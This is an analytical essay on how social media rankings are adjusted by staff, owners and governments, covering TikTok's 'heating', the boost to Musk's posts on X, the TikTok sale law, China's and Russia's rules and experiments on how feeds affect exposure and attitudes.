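TikTok staff can pick a video and set how many views the system will deliver to it, a practice they call "heating". Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed this in January 2023, based on internal documents and six current and former employees, according to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*. TikTok confirmed the practice and said it used heating to introduce celebrities and new creators. According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, staff often used it to win over influencers and brands the company wanted as partners.

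According to the internal documents, heated videos made up 1 to 2 per cent of daily views. TikTok answered that it had heated only 0.002 per cent of videos in American feeds (Relevant Audience, *The Secret “Heating” Button*, 2023). The first figure is a share of views, while the second seems to be a share of videos. If both hold for the same feeds, a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. TikTok also had a feature that told users why a video had appeared, but its explanations left out heating.

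Twitter reportedly boosted its owner's posts. In February 2023 Elon Musk's post about the Super Bowl got 9.1 million views, while President Biden's got 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, a newsletter report based on interviews and internal documents, describes what followed. Musk flew back to California to demand answers, his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon Twitter had code that let his posts skip the quality filters and the limit on posts by one author. The code also multiplied their score by 1,000, a factor so large that the predictions hardly matter. Staff called it the "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk, and later lowered the factor.

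Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* that Musk called the article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" he held responsible for it. Musk also said that his likes and views over six months disproved the story, and mentioned a brief bug.

The public numbers fit Platformer's account better than Musk's. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, took the first week of February as a baseline. From 13 to 16 February, the running average of views on Musk's posts reached four standard deviations above it, while Biden's showed no such rise. The chance that a viewer would like one of Musk's posts didn't change. A boost would increase views without making viewers more likely to like the posts, but a surge of public interest probably wouldn't. A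 bug could produce the same pattern, though, so one has to rely on Platformer's sources for the order and the motive.

When Twitter published its code in March 2023, readers found a label called "author_is_elon". *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that engineers said the label only tracked how his posts performed. Musk said he had never heard of it, and Twitter removed it. Messing noticed that metrics about Musk's account went into the system that Twitter had historically used to decide whether to launch a change. Staff could have protected his account without any multiplier by shelving changes that made its numbers fall, though nobody has shown that they did.

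### A jump that proves less than it seems to

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed him soon afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, found that engagement with Musk's account jumped around that date. They compared his posts from January to October 2024 with those of other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

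| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how the researchers located the break with a test that adds up deviations from the average over time. They then subtracted the other accounts' change from Musk's, which left his posts with a gain of about 6.4 million views.

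That subtraction isolates an override only if engagement with Musk's account would otherwise have changed as much as it did for the other accounts, and there is little reason to think so. He had just become a leading figure in the campaign. Likes per view in the table also rose by about a fifth for Musk and by nearly half for the comparison accounts. More exposure alone wouldn't do that, which suggests that people were keener on political posts that summer. A general change to the ranking could also have favoured him without anyone singling him out.

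In a second phase, covering five popular accounts from each party and 56,184 posts, Graham and Andrejevic found a break on 14 July in every kind of engagement. Republican accounts gained more views than Democratic ones, but retweets showed no significant partisan difference. X had restricted researchers' access, so some posts may be missing, and it didn't answer a request for comment. Graham and Andrejevic concede that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems. They also write that it would be surprising if Musk were not tilting the platform towards Trump, but they base that judgement on his record, not on these data.

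In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X that autumn and recorded the posts that appeared. This gets closer to what users see than guessing at exposure from engagement, but it can't show whether somebody ordered a change.

### Intervention or concealment

Although Thune had political reasons to attack Facebook's editors, he said that private companies were "fully entitled to espouse their own views". He objected that Facebook had relied on human judgement more than it had admitted. Apple's editors did similar work openly, so readers could tell that people had chosen the list. Much of the anger over Trending Topics and heating seems to have arisen because people had mistaken staff's choices for a measure of popularity.

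Disclosure wouldn't have satisfied people who object to the power itself and to how few people held it. Meta announced its reduction of political content, explained it and kept a log, but *Mother Jones* still lost readers under a policy it had no say in. If Musk had announced his multiplier in advance, his posts would still have crowded out other people's.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of how they demote abuse secret, since a spammer who knows the exact cut-off will stay just below it. That reason doesn't apply to heating, because labelling the videos that staff have promoted wouldn't help spammers. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step".

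## How governments gain influence over feeds

A government can change what a feed shows without touching the ranking code. The United States forced a sale of TikTok and sent a warning letter to Apple's chief executive, China made companies register their algorithms, and Russia made news aggregators liable for what they list. In each case the company's own staff make the change, using the filters, weights and overrides they already had. Users see an ordinary feed and can't tell that an official influenced it.

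### The law that forced TikTok's sale

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, developed the app's recommender system in China. American officials worried that Beijing could demand data on Americans, because Chinese law obliges ByteDance to assist the state's intelligence work. They also worried that whoever controls the recommender could quietly promote some videos and suppress others.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States starting 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the American operation. For the sale to qualify, the president had to determine that no foreign adversary would control the app afterwards and that the American business would keep no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

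TikTok and a group of its users challenged the sale law, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. American courts are strictest with laws that target speech for its content, which must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drafted. Content-neutral laws get "intermediate scrutiny", which means they must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden much more speech than necessary. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the sale law. It found that the law targeted control of TikTok regardless of what users posted, and that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China was a purpose unrelated to content. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. TikTok argued that China had better ways to gather intelligence and was unlikely to use the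 app for this, but the justices deferred to Congress on that question.

The appeals court had accepted the worry about manipulation as a compelling reason for the law, but the Supreme Court did not rule on it, finding that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, welcomed the omission. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Still, nearly every online service collects data, so a legislature that mainly wanted to change who controls a feed could try the same argument.

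The deadline then passed without enforcement. The law allowed one extension of at most 90 days, but President Trump granted several. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes letters in which the attorney general assured Apple, Google, Oracle and others that the government would not enforce the law. For a year, TikTok's American partners depended on the administration's goodwill to avoid large penalties. That gave the White House leverage, whether or not anyone used it to make requests about content.

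### What changed hands

The sale closed on 22 January 2026 and created the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Most of the terms below come from its founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Caixin Global (2025) reports that ByteDance licenses its rights in the algorithm to the venture and wholly owns the companies that run the shop and the advertising.

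| Matter | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, 15% each; ByteDance, 19.9%; eight other investors, the remaining 35.1% |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | The joint venture, using US users' data |
| Hosting the algorithm and the data | Oracle, in its US cloud |
| Reviewing the source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Moderation policy and decisions | The joint venture |
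| Intellectual property in the algorithm | ByteDance |
| Shopping, advertising, marketing and links with TikTok elsewhere | ByteDance's companies |

Silver Lake is an American private equity firm. MGX is an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and an MGX executive sits on the venture's security committee. Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide, is one of the venture's seven directors. ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent of the venture, just below the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled.

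Retraining a ranking model replaces the numbers it has learned from users' behaviour, but doesn't by itself change the model's design, the reactions it predicts or the weight each reaction gets. The venture may also "update" the algorithm, so its staff can presumably change those too, but they start from ByteDance's design. Sifaoui (2026) points out in *The TikTok saga* that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't alter it on its own or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. In a brief published the day after the deal closed, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, says the arrangement may breach the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm (FDD, 2026). Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance itself proposed years earlier.

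The government has since relied heavily on the retraining to justify allowing TikTok on official devices. An older law bans the app from federal devices if ByteDance, or a company it owns, developed or provides it. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the White House that the ban didn't cover the venture's version of the app. In its formal opinion in July, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the office argued that ByteDance no longer counts as the developer because the venture is revising the most important part of the software, and that a 19.9 per cent stake without control isn't ownership. For the facts, the lawyers relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. Before the opinion appeared, the White House told executive branch staff that they could download TikTok onto official devices if their agency allowed it. In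 August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) withdrew the budget office's guidance on enforcing the ban. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) mocked the opinion, noting that users never had to switch to a new app.

Two software engineers with shares in TikTok's competitors are challenging the deal in court. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, by their lawyer, Ballou (2026), alleges a "deep and ongoing" relationship with ByteDance, citing a former TikTok employee who it says has come forward with detailed knowledge of it. *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's answer that the engineers sued too late and lack standing, so the case could end before any judge looks at how the algorithm is run. *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (Vamshidhar and Ligon, 2026) reports that in July the court referred the government's motion to dismiss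 to the judges who will hear the merits.

### The missing views of January 2026

Within days of the sale, people who posted about politics saw their videos get no views. Many of the videos were about immigration raids in Minneapolis, where federal agents had shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote, "TikTok is now state-controlled media" (Reason, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom announced an investigation. The company blamed a power cut at a data centre, which it said had caused a "cascading systems failure" (PBS News Hour).

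Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, by eight academics, tested the censorship claims by comparing the number of public posts that mentioned the raids, the two victims, Trump or Jeffrey Epstein with the number that mentioned recipes or the Oscars. If someone had been suppressing political posts, posts about recipes and the Oscars should have continued as usual. But posts on every topic fell to almost nothing on 25 January, the morning of the reported outage. Posts about the raids and the victims recovered about a day later. Total views dropped in the same way for political and other videos, then began to recover.

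That is good evidence against a broad block on political posts, but weaker evidence against a selective one. The researchers concede that TikTok could have held back posts critical of Trump while favourable posts with the same keywords took their place, and that a small number of demoted posts wouldn't show in the totals. They also had no access to anyone's For You feed or private messages, so they couldn't test reports that TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein" in chats.

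*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) examined whether one political side reached fewer viewers than the other. In April, the researchers followed 67 accounts that were for or against Trump, immigration enforcement, or Israel, and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, collecting 556,946 readings. When they treated each reading as separate evidence, one side's reach looked so much lower that chance could hardly explain it (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). But most of a video's view count in any hour is carried over from the hour before, and each account supplied more than 8,000 readings on average. When the researchers compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. The side that had seemed suppressed had bigger accounts, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic.

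The method could detect differences, since it found that critics of Trump and supporters of the Palestinians got more reactions per view than their opponents. So the study makes a large penalty on either side of those two disputes unlikely, though it can't rule out a small one or one that affected particular posts. It had too few videos about immigration enforcement to judge that topic, which people had complained about most in January.

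Neither test would detect a gradual change. The Good Authority data stop a week after the sale, and the hourly panel has no data from before April for comparison. The Good Authority researchers also warn that false accusations can do harm. If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company has less to lose by favouring it.

### China's register of algorithms

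China can influence how a service ranks content without changing who owns it. The Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to actively present information that fits mainstream values in key places, including the first screen of the home page, lists of trending searches, rankings and pop-up notices. They must also have a procedure for staff to intervene manually.

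Chinese law requires companies to be able to override their feeds' rankings, which gives officials a direct way to influence what people see. The regulator leaves the choice of stories to the company. An editor or engineer who knows what the authorities currently consider mainstream pins an approved item to the top or raises its score. When an override of this kind became public in the United States, it caused a scandal. Because "positive energy", the official term for content that should be promoted, has no exact definition, a careful Chinese company will do somewhat more than the minimum.

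Under article 24, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing gives the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including the one behind Douyin, ByteDance's video app for China. The public entries describe each system in general terms and include nothing comparable to the weights that X has released, so the state learns much more from the register than users do. Fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can also order a service to stop updating its content, which would hurt a feed far more.

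Parts of China's rules would appeal to critics of American platforms. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and providers may not design algorithms to cause addiction. The EU's platform law also requires the largest services to offer a feed without profiling. But China's rules don't protect users from the state's influence, and a user who switches off personalisation will still see the state-approved items on the first screen.

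In 2023, China extended the filing duty to chatbots and services that generate synthetic media. In November 2024, it began a campaign pressing platforms to deal with rigged trending lists and "information cocoons", feeds that show people only more of the same.

A firm backed by China's internet regulator also owns 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for some of the group's core technology in China, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. The stake comes with a board seat, which can give the state more influence than the percentage suggests. This is relevant to American lawyers' argument that a 19.9 per cent stake without control is harmless.

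### Russia's liability rule and Yandex News

Russia made news aggregators' legal liability depend on which sources they list. A law in force since 1 January 2017 covers aggregators with more than a million daily visitors, above all Yandex News, whose top headlines appeared on the front page of the country's main search engine. The aggregator's owner must check reports of public importance and is liable for false ones. The law exempts news copied word for word from a state body's website, or from an outlet that the authorities can identify and hold responsible under Russian media law.

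No aggregator can check thousands of reports a day, so in practice aggregators rely on the exemption for registered sources. Suppose that a state agency and a website run by exiled journalists both report on a street protest. An aggregator can safely list the agency's report even if it is wrong, but it risks a fine for listing the exiles' report unless it can prove that the report is true. A cautious company therefore leaves out unregistered sources before ranking starts. Its formula can then treat all the remaining articles alike, and its engineers can truthfully say that nobody adjusts the headlines by hand. An audit of the formula alone would not detect the excluded sources.

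Whether Yandex's search engine, a separate product, promotes Russian state media more than Google does depends on the comparison. *Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) measured how often the two search engines returned state-affiliated outlets for popular searches over 90 days. These outlets made up 3.73 per cent of the articles on Yandex, and Google ranked them about twice as favourably. But Google also returned more news of every kind. A control group of five outlets, including the BBC and the independent *Novaya Gazeta*, appeared 3.45 times as often on Google as on Yandex. Relative to that group, state media were more prominent on Yandex, where they outnumbered it by about seven to one, compared with four to one on Google.

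Russians who used Google saw more state media in total, but those who used Yandex saw less coverage to balance it. The second difference seems to matter more for a reader's chance of encountering another view. Its cause is unclear, because state outlets may simply publish more, and the aggregator law doesn't cover ordinary search results.

Yandex sold its news service in 2022 to VK, a social media company controlled by state-linked shareholders. By then the liability rule had influenced which news the service showed for five years under a private owner.

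### A letter to Apple

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. On 11 February 2026 he published a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, citing reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones. He asked Cook to review whether the app's curation matched Apple's terms of service and, if it didn't, to "take corrective action swiftly" (Bloomberg Government, *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation*, 2026).

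American officials can't simply order a news app to be balanced, so Ferguson relied on consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission lists three ways in which favouring articles for their politics might be illegal. It might break the company's own terms, mislead consumers who reasonably expect otherwise and aren't told, or cause them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Ferguson added that the agency is not the "speech police" (Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026)).

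The reports came from the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group. Its campaign arm, MRC Free Speech America (2026), counted more than 620 stories from left-leaning and centrist outlets that Apple News featured in January. According to a headline cited in a follow-up letter from Senator Blackburn's office, 440 of 620 (71 per cent) came from outlets left of centre. The group's list of favoured outlets includes The Athletic, which covers sport, so it was classifying stories by publisher rather than by content. The count also needs to be compared with the mix of stories that publishers offer Apple. A neutral editor would feature many stories from the favoured outlets if they supplied most of what was on offer. The complaint has more force if conservative outlets offer plenty of stories and Apple's editors never pick them.

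The deception theory would fit a company that advertised a neutral list and secretly barred one side. But Apple has long been open about using editors for its top stories, and Ferguson didn't cite any term that Apple might have broken, as Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026) noted. Without a broken promise, the case rests on what consumers "reasonably expect" of a news page, and the official who judges those expectations belongs to a political party with an interest in the answer.

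According to 9to5Mac, Ferguson accepts that the First Amendment protects technology firms' speech but argues that it doesn't protect unfair or deceptive practices. Choosing which articles to feature is editing, though, and the Supreme Court repeated in the TikTok case that selecting and presenting content counts as speech. In 2024 the Court also held unanimously, in a case about the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. A court would have to decide whether Ferguson's letter was persuasion or a threat. The letter imposed no penalty, but the agency that sent it can investigate and sue Apple.

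The letter may never reach a court, because it can influence Apple without a lawsuit. Apple's easiest response would be to quietly feature a few more conservative outlets and wait for the matter to pass. Newsday reported that Apple didn't immediately reply to a request for comment. If its editors did change their choices, readers couldn't tell whether the letter or the news was the reason.

### The security case and the new controllers

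There is a serious case for acting against ByteDance. The company confirmed that its employees looked up journalists' data, and Chinese law gives it little room to refuse the state. A government need not wait until an adversary has misused an app on 170 million phones, particularly since outsiders would struggle to detect misuse of a recommender. But the remedy was badly matched to the danger. Sifaoui recalls that when TikTok briefly went offline in January 2025, many users moved to RedNote, another Chinese-owned app that had received far less scrutiny. After the sale, ByteDance kept the advertising, the shop and the underlying algorithm.

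It also gave control of the feed to investors who needed the president's approval to buy it. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, has ties to Trump, and users who suspected censorship in January often mentioned those ties. There is no good evidence so far that the new owners have biased the feed. In some respects they are easier to hold to account than ByteDance, since Congress can summon them and American courts can make them hand over documents.

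If the feed's new controllers ever used it for politics, they would have a stronger legal defence than ByteDance had. The Supreme Court noted that ByteDance has no First Amendment rights for what it does abroad, which helped the government to act against it. An American company that decides to favour one party in its ranking can probably claim full First Amendment protection. An administration that benefited from the ranking would also have no reason to challenge it in court.

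The security argument supports letting outsiders check the recommender, a measure that doesn't depend on trusting any owner. The Good Authority researchers want platforms to open their systems to independent study because the data TikTok now provides are too limited to settle disputes like January's. Such access would help expose manipulation by Beijing, the White House or an investor acting alone.

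## What ranking changes in what people see and believe

People arguing about feeds often merge three claims: that ranking changes what people see, that it changes what they think, and that somebody wanted it to. Each can be true without the next. Researchers can test the first claim by comparing two feeds, but to test the second they have to change people's feeds at random and question them afterwards. Researchers can't learn what the company wanted from either method.

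### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Meta allowed a randomized experiment on its platforms during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared consenting users given a chronological feed for three months with a control group left on the usual algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The academics proposed the questions and had the final say over the text. Meta could turn a question down only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

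People with a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and what they saw changed a lot. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences.

A chronological feed also favors some sources, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. A site that publishes many dubious stories may do well in it. A chronological feed may therefore contain no less misinformation than an algorithmic one, contrary to what people who blame the algorithm would expect.

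Researchers disagree about whether the algorithm also showed people more from their own political side. González-Bailón and Lazer, who worked on the Meta project, stress that it increased posts from like-minded sources more than it reduced posts from the other side. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* cites the supplementary material, which shows that ranking reduced *political* content from like-minded sources. Both findings can be true because most of what people see from like-minded friends and pages isn't about politics.

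The two groups didn't differ significantly in their views on issues, political knowledge or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one). Related experiments from 2020 changed the feed in other ways, with similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting such sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports that cutting untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent also had no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before.

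A fourth experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Their opinions stayed the same too, but they knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance people learn from it.

These large experiments make it unlikely that three months of a different feed greatly changes a person's politics. But they can't detect effects that work through other people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking also influences what people write. Publishers had changed their posts to suit Facebook's 2018 formula, and a chronological feed for a few thousand users would have given them no reason to change back.

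In the same study, Twitter users reported how they felt straight after reading individual posts. Posts picked by engagement ranking left them warmer towards their own side and cooler towards the other than posts from a chronological timeline did. These were immediate reactions and may well have faded within hours.

### The emergency measures

Facebook's algorithm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues note in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the control group spent much of it using a feed that Meta had altered to reduce such news.

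Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta to count views of more than a thousand news outlets over about a year. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24 per cent after the election and rose again in March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9 per cent difference.

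By a rough calculation, if the measures had applied throughout the experiment and had lowered the untrustworthy share by the full 24 per cent, the algorithmic feed without them would still have had about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The measures applied for only part of the time, which would make the correction smaller, but a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, one by reports against whoever posted and the other by ratings of news outlets. Correcting for the measures would probably shrink the algorithm's advantage but not reverse it.

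*Science* published the criticism with a letter from the original researchers, Courthouse News reported. Their paper had already cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced its algorithm changes at the time, but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The omission was still serious, because academics register their plans before an experiment but a platform can change what they are measuring without registering anything.

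This criticism matters less for the finding on attitudes. That finding also comes from a comparison with an algorithm that showed unusually little untrustworthy content. But removing 70 per cent of such content had no measurable effect on opinions either, so a control feed with somewhat more of it would probably not have changed the result.

### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta experiment tested what happens when people leave an algorithm after long use, but it couldn't test what happens when they start using one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They didn't need the company's help because X lets users choose between an algorithmic tab and a chronological one.

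The researchers recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov, all of them Americans who used X at least several times a month. They asked which feed each person was using, then randomly assigned everyone to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it. The study ran from July to September 2023 and lasted about seven weeks for each participant. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which is X's default.

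| Percentage in the final survey | Began chronological: stayed | Began chronological: switched on | Began algorithmic: stayed | Began algorithmic: switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Republican-leaning policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
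| Negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the algorithm on raised the priority participants gave to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. Scores on this question seem to come in thirds. If so, the same average rise would result if one participant in seven swapped one of their three priorities for one of these issues. An index of all the questions on policy and current events also rose, by 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.004), so the result is unlikely to be a fluke in a single question.

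Turning the algorithm off changed none of these answers significantly, although three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Partisanship and affective polarization (how people feel about the other party) didn't change in either part, but some people came to see different issues as urgent.

Seven weeks may be too short to change a party loyalty. Feelings about the other party can change faster under a stronger treatment. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed these feelings in ten days by moving hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users.

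People who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along. On Zelensky, the two groups were at 40.9 and 41.0 per cent. One would expect this if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect lasts. But the groups also differ in age, education and race, so the match could be partly luck.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed participants posts by conservative activists, and some participants began to follow them. After seven weeks, the *chronological* feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off it. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to, and so still sees much of the same content.

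This would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. It fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether and so also lost the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving before the 2020 election lowered reported voting for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

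The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Users who had picked the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm for reasons the survey didn't cover, such as a wish for control. The evidence on follows is also limited, because only 556 people who began on the chronological feed shared their accounts, and the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent amounts to about ten people.

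The shift in attitudes seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample excluded occasional users, who are probably affected less. The results describe X in 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump and well before X rewrote its ranking system in 2026.

Even a small shift may matter because of who uses X. About 21 per cent of American adults say they use it, according to Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). These users include journalists and politicians, who carry its topics into newspapers and parliaments.

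### What X's feed favours

The evidence that ranking changes exposure is much stronger, and some of it predates Musk. Twitter researchers worked with academics on an experiment that kept about two million users on a chronological feed (Huszár and colleagues, 2022). According to Ibrahim and Girmay, the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole groups, they found no significant link between party and amplification. They also found no sign that the algorithm favoured extreme groups, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025).

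Gauthier and colleagues measured exposure too, with a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of a participant's feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent and still outnumbered conservative posts by almost two to one. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Part of that drop is probably because newsrooms post often, which gives them a lot of space in a chronological feed.

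In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with software. They wrote 14 personas based on American census and opinion data, each with an age, a home town, an education and a political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. The language model GPT-4o read every post in character and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. From election day, 5 November 2024, to 28 November, the 1,120 accounts browsed in four sessions a day on the algorithmic feed and four on the chronological one. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts.

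The baseline was the account's own chronological feed:

amplification = (share in the algorithmic feed ÷ share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

Political posts made up 38.0 per cent of the chronological feed, and ranking amplified them by 14.2 per cent, to about 43 per cent.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
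|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Sets groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Left-leaning personas saw more right-leaning posts and far more toxic posts, rather than more left-leaning ones, so the feed was not merely giving people more of what they agree with. A system that counts angry replies as engagement could produce this result.

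The large percentage for toxic posts starts from a small base. Overall, their share rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent.

The personas chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so the company's recommendations had already influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline. That feed contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, while the feeds of Gauthier's human participants leaned left. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the year and the method of classifying posts also differed. Still, if the algorithm influences whom people follow, a comparison with the chronological feed will tend to understate its influence.

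Other reasons for caution are that the accounts were brand new, the software had instructions to react to at least one post in five, and X has since replaced the algorithm. Morosini and colleagues also varied the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. On average this made almost no difference, but the effects on individual personas varied more than chance would explain and sometimes went in opposite directions.

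Not all other platforms treat politics as X does. On the social network Bluesky, people with an engagement-based feed saw 57.3 per cent more political posts after the election than people with a chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed had more politics than the algorithmic one. Whether ranking promotes politics therefore depends on what the company's formula rewards and what the feed would otherwise have shown.

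### One video or one account

An audit can also find a bias that isn't there. In Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok audit, an apparent gap in reach between political sides vanished once they compared accounts. They measured the gap with an effect size from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither side tends to reach more viewers per follower, and a positive figure means that the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side tends to reach more.

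| Unit compared | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.08 (p = 0.71) | 0.06 (p = 0.81) |
| Video | 0.40 (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.24 (p = 4 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Hourly reading | p too small for the software to represent | p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |

The 173,050 hourly readings of videos on the three topics provided about as much information as 960 separate videos, and the videos came from a few dozen accounts.

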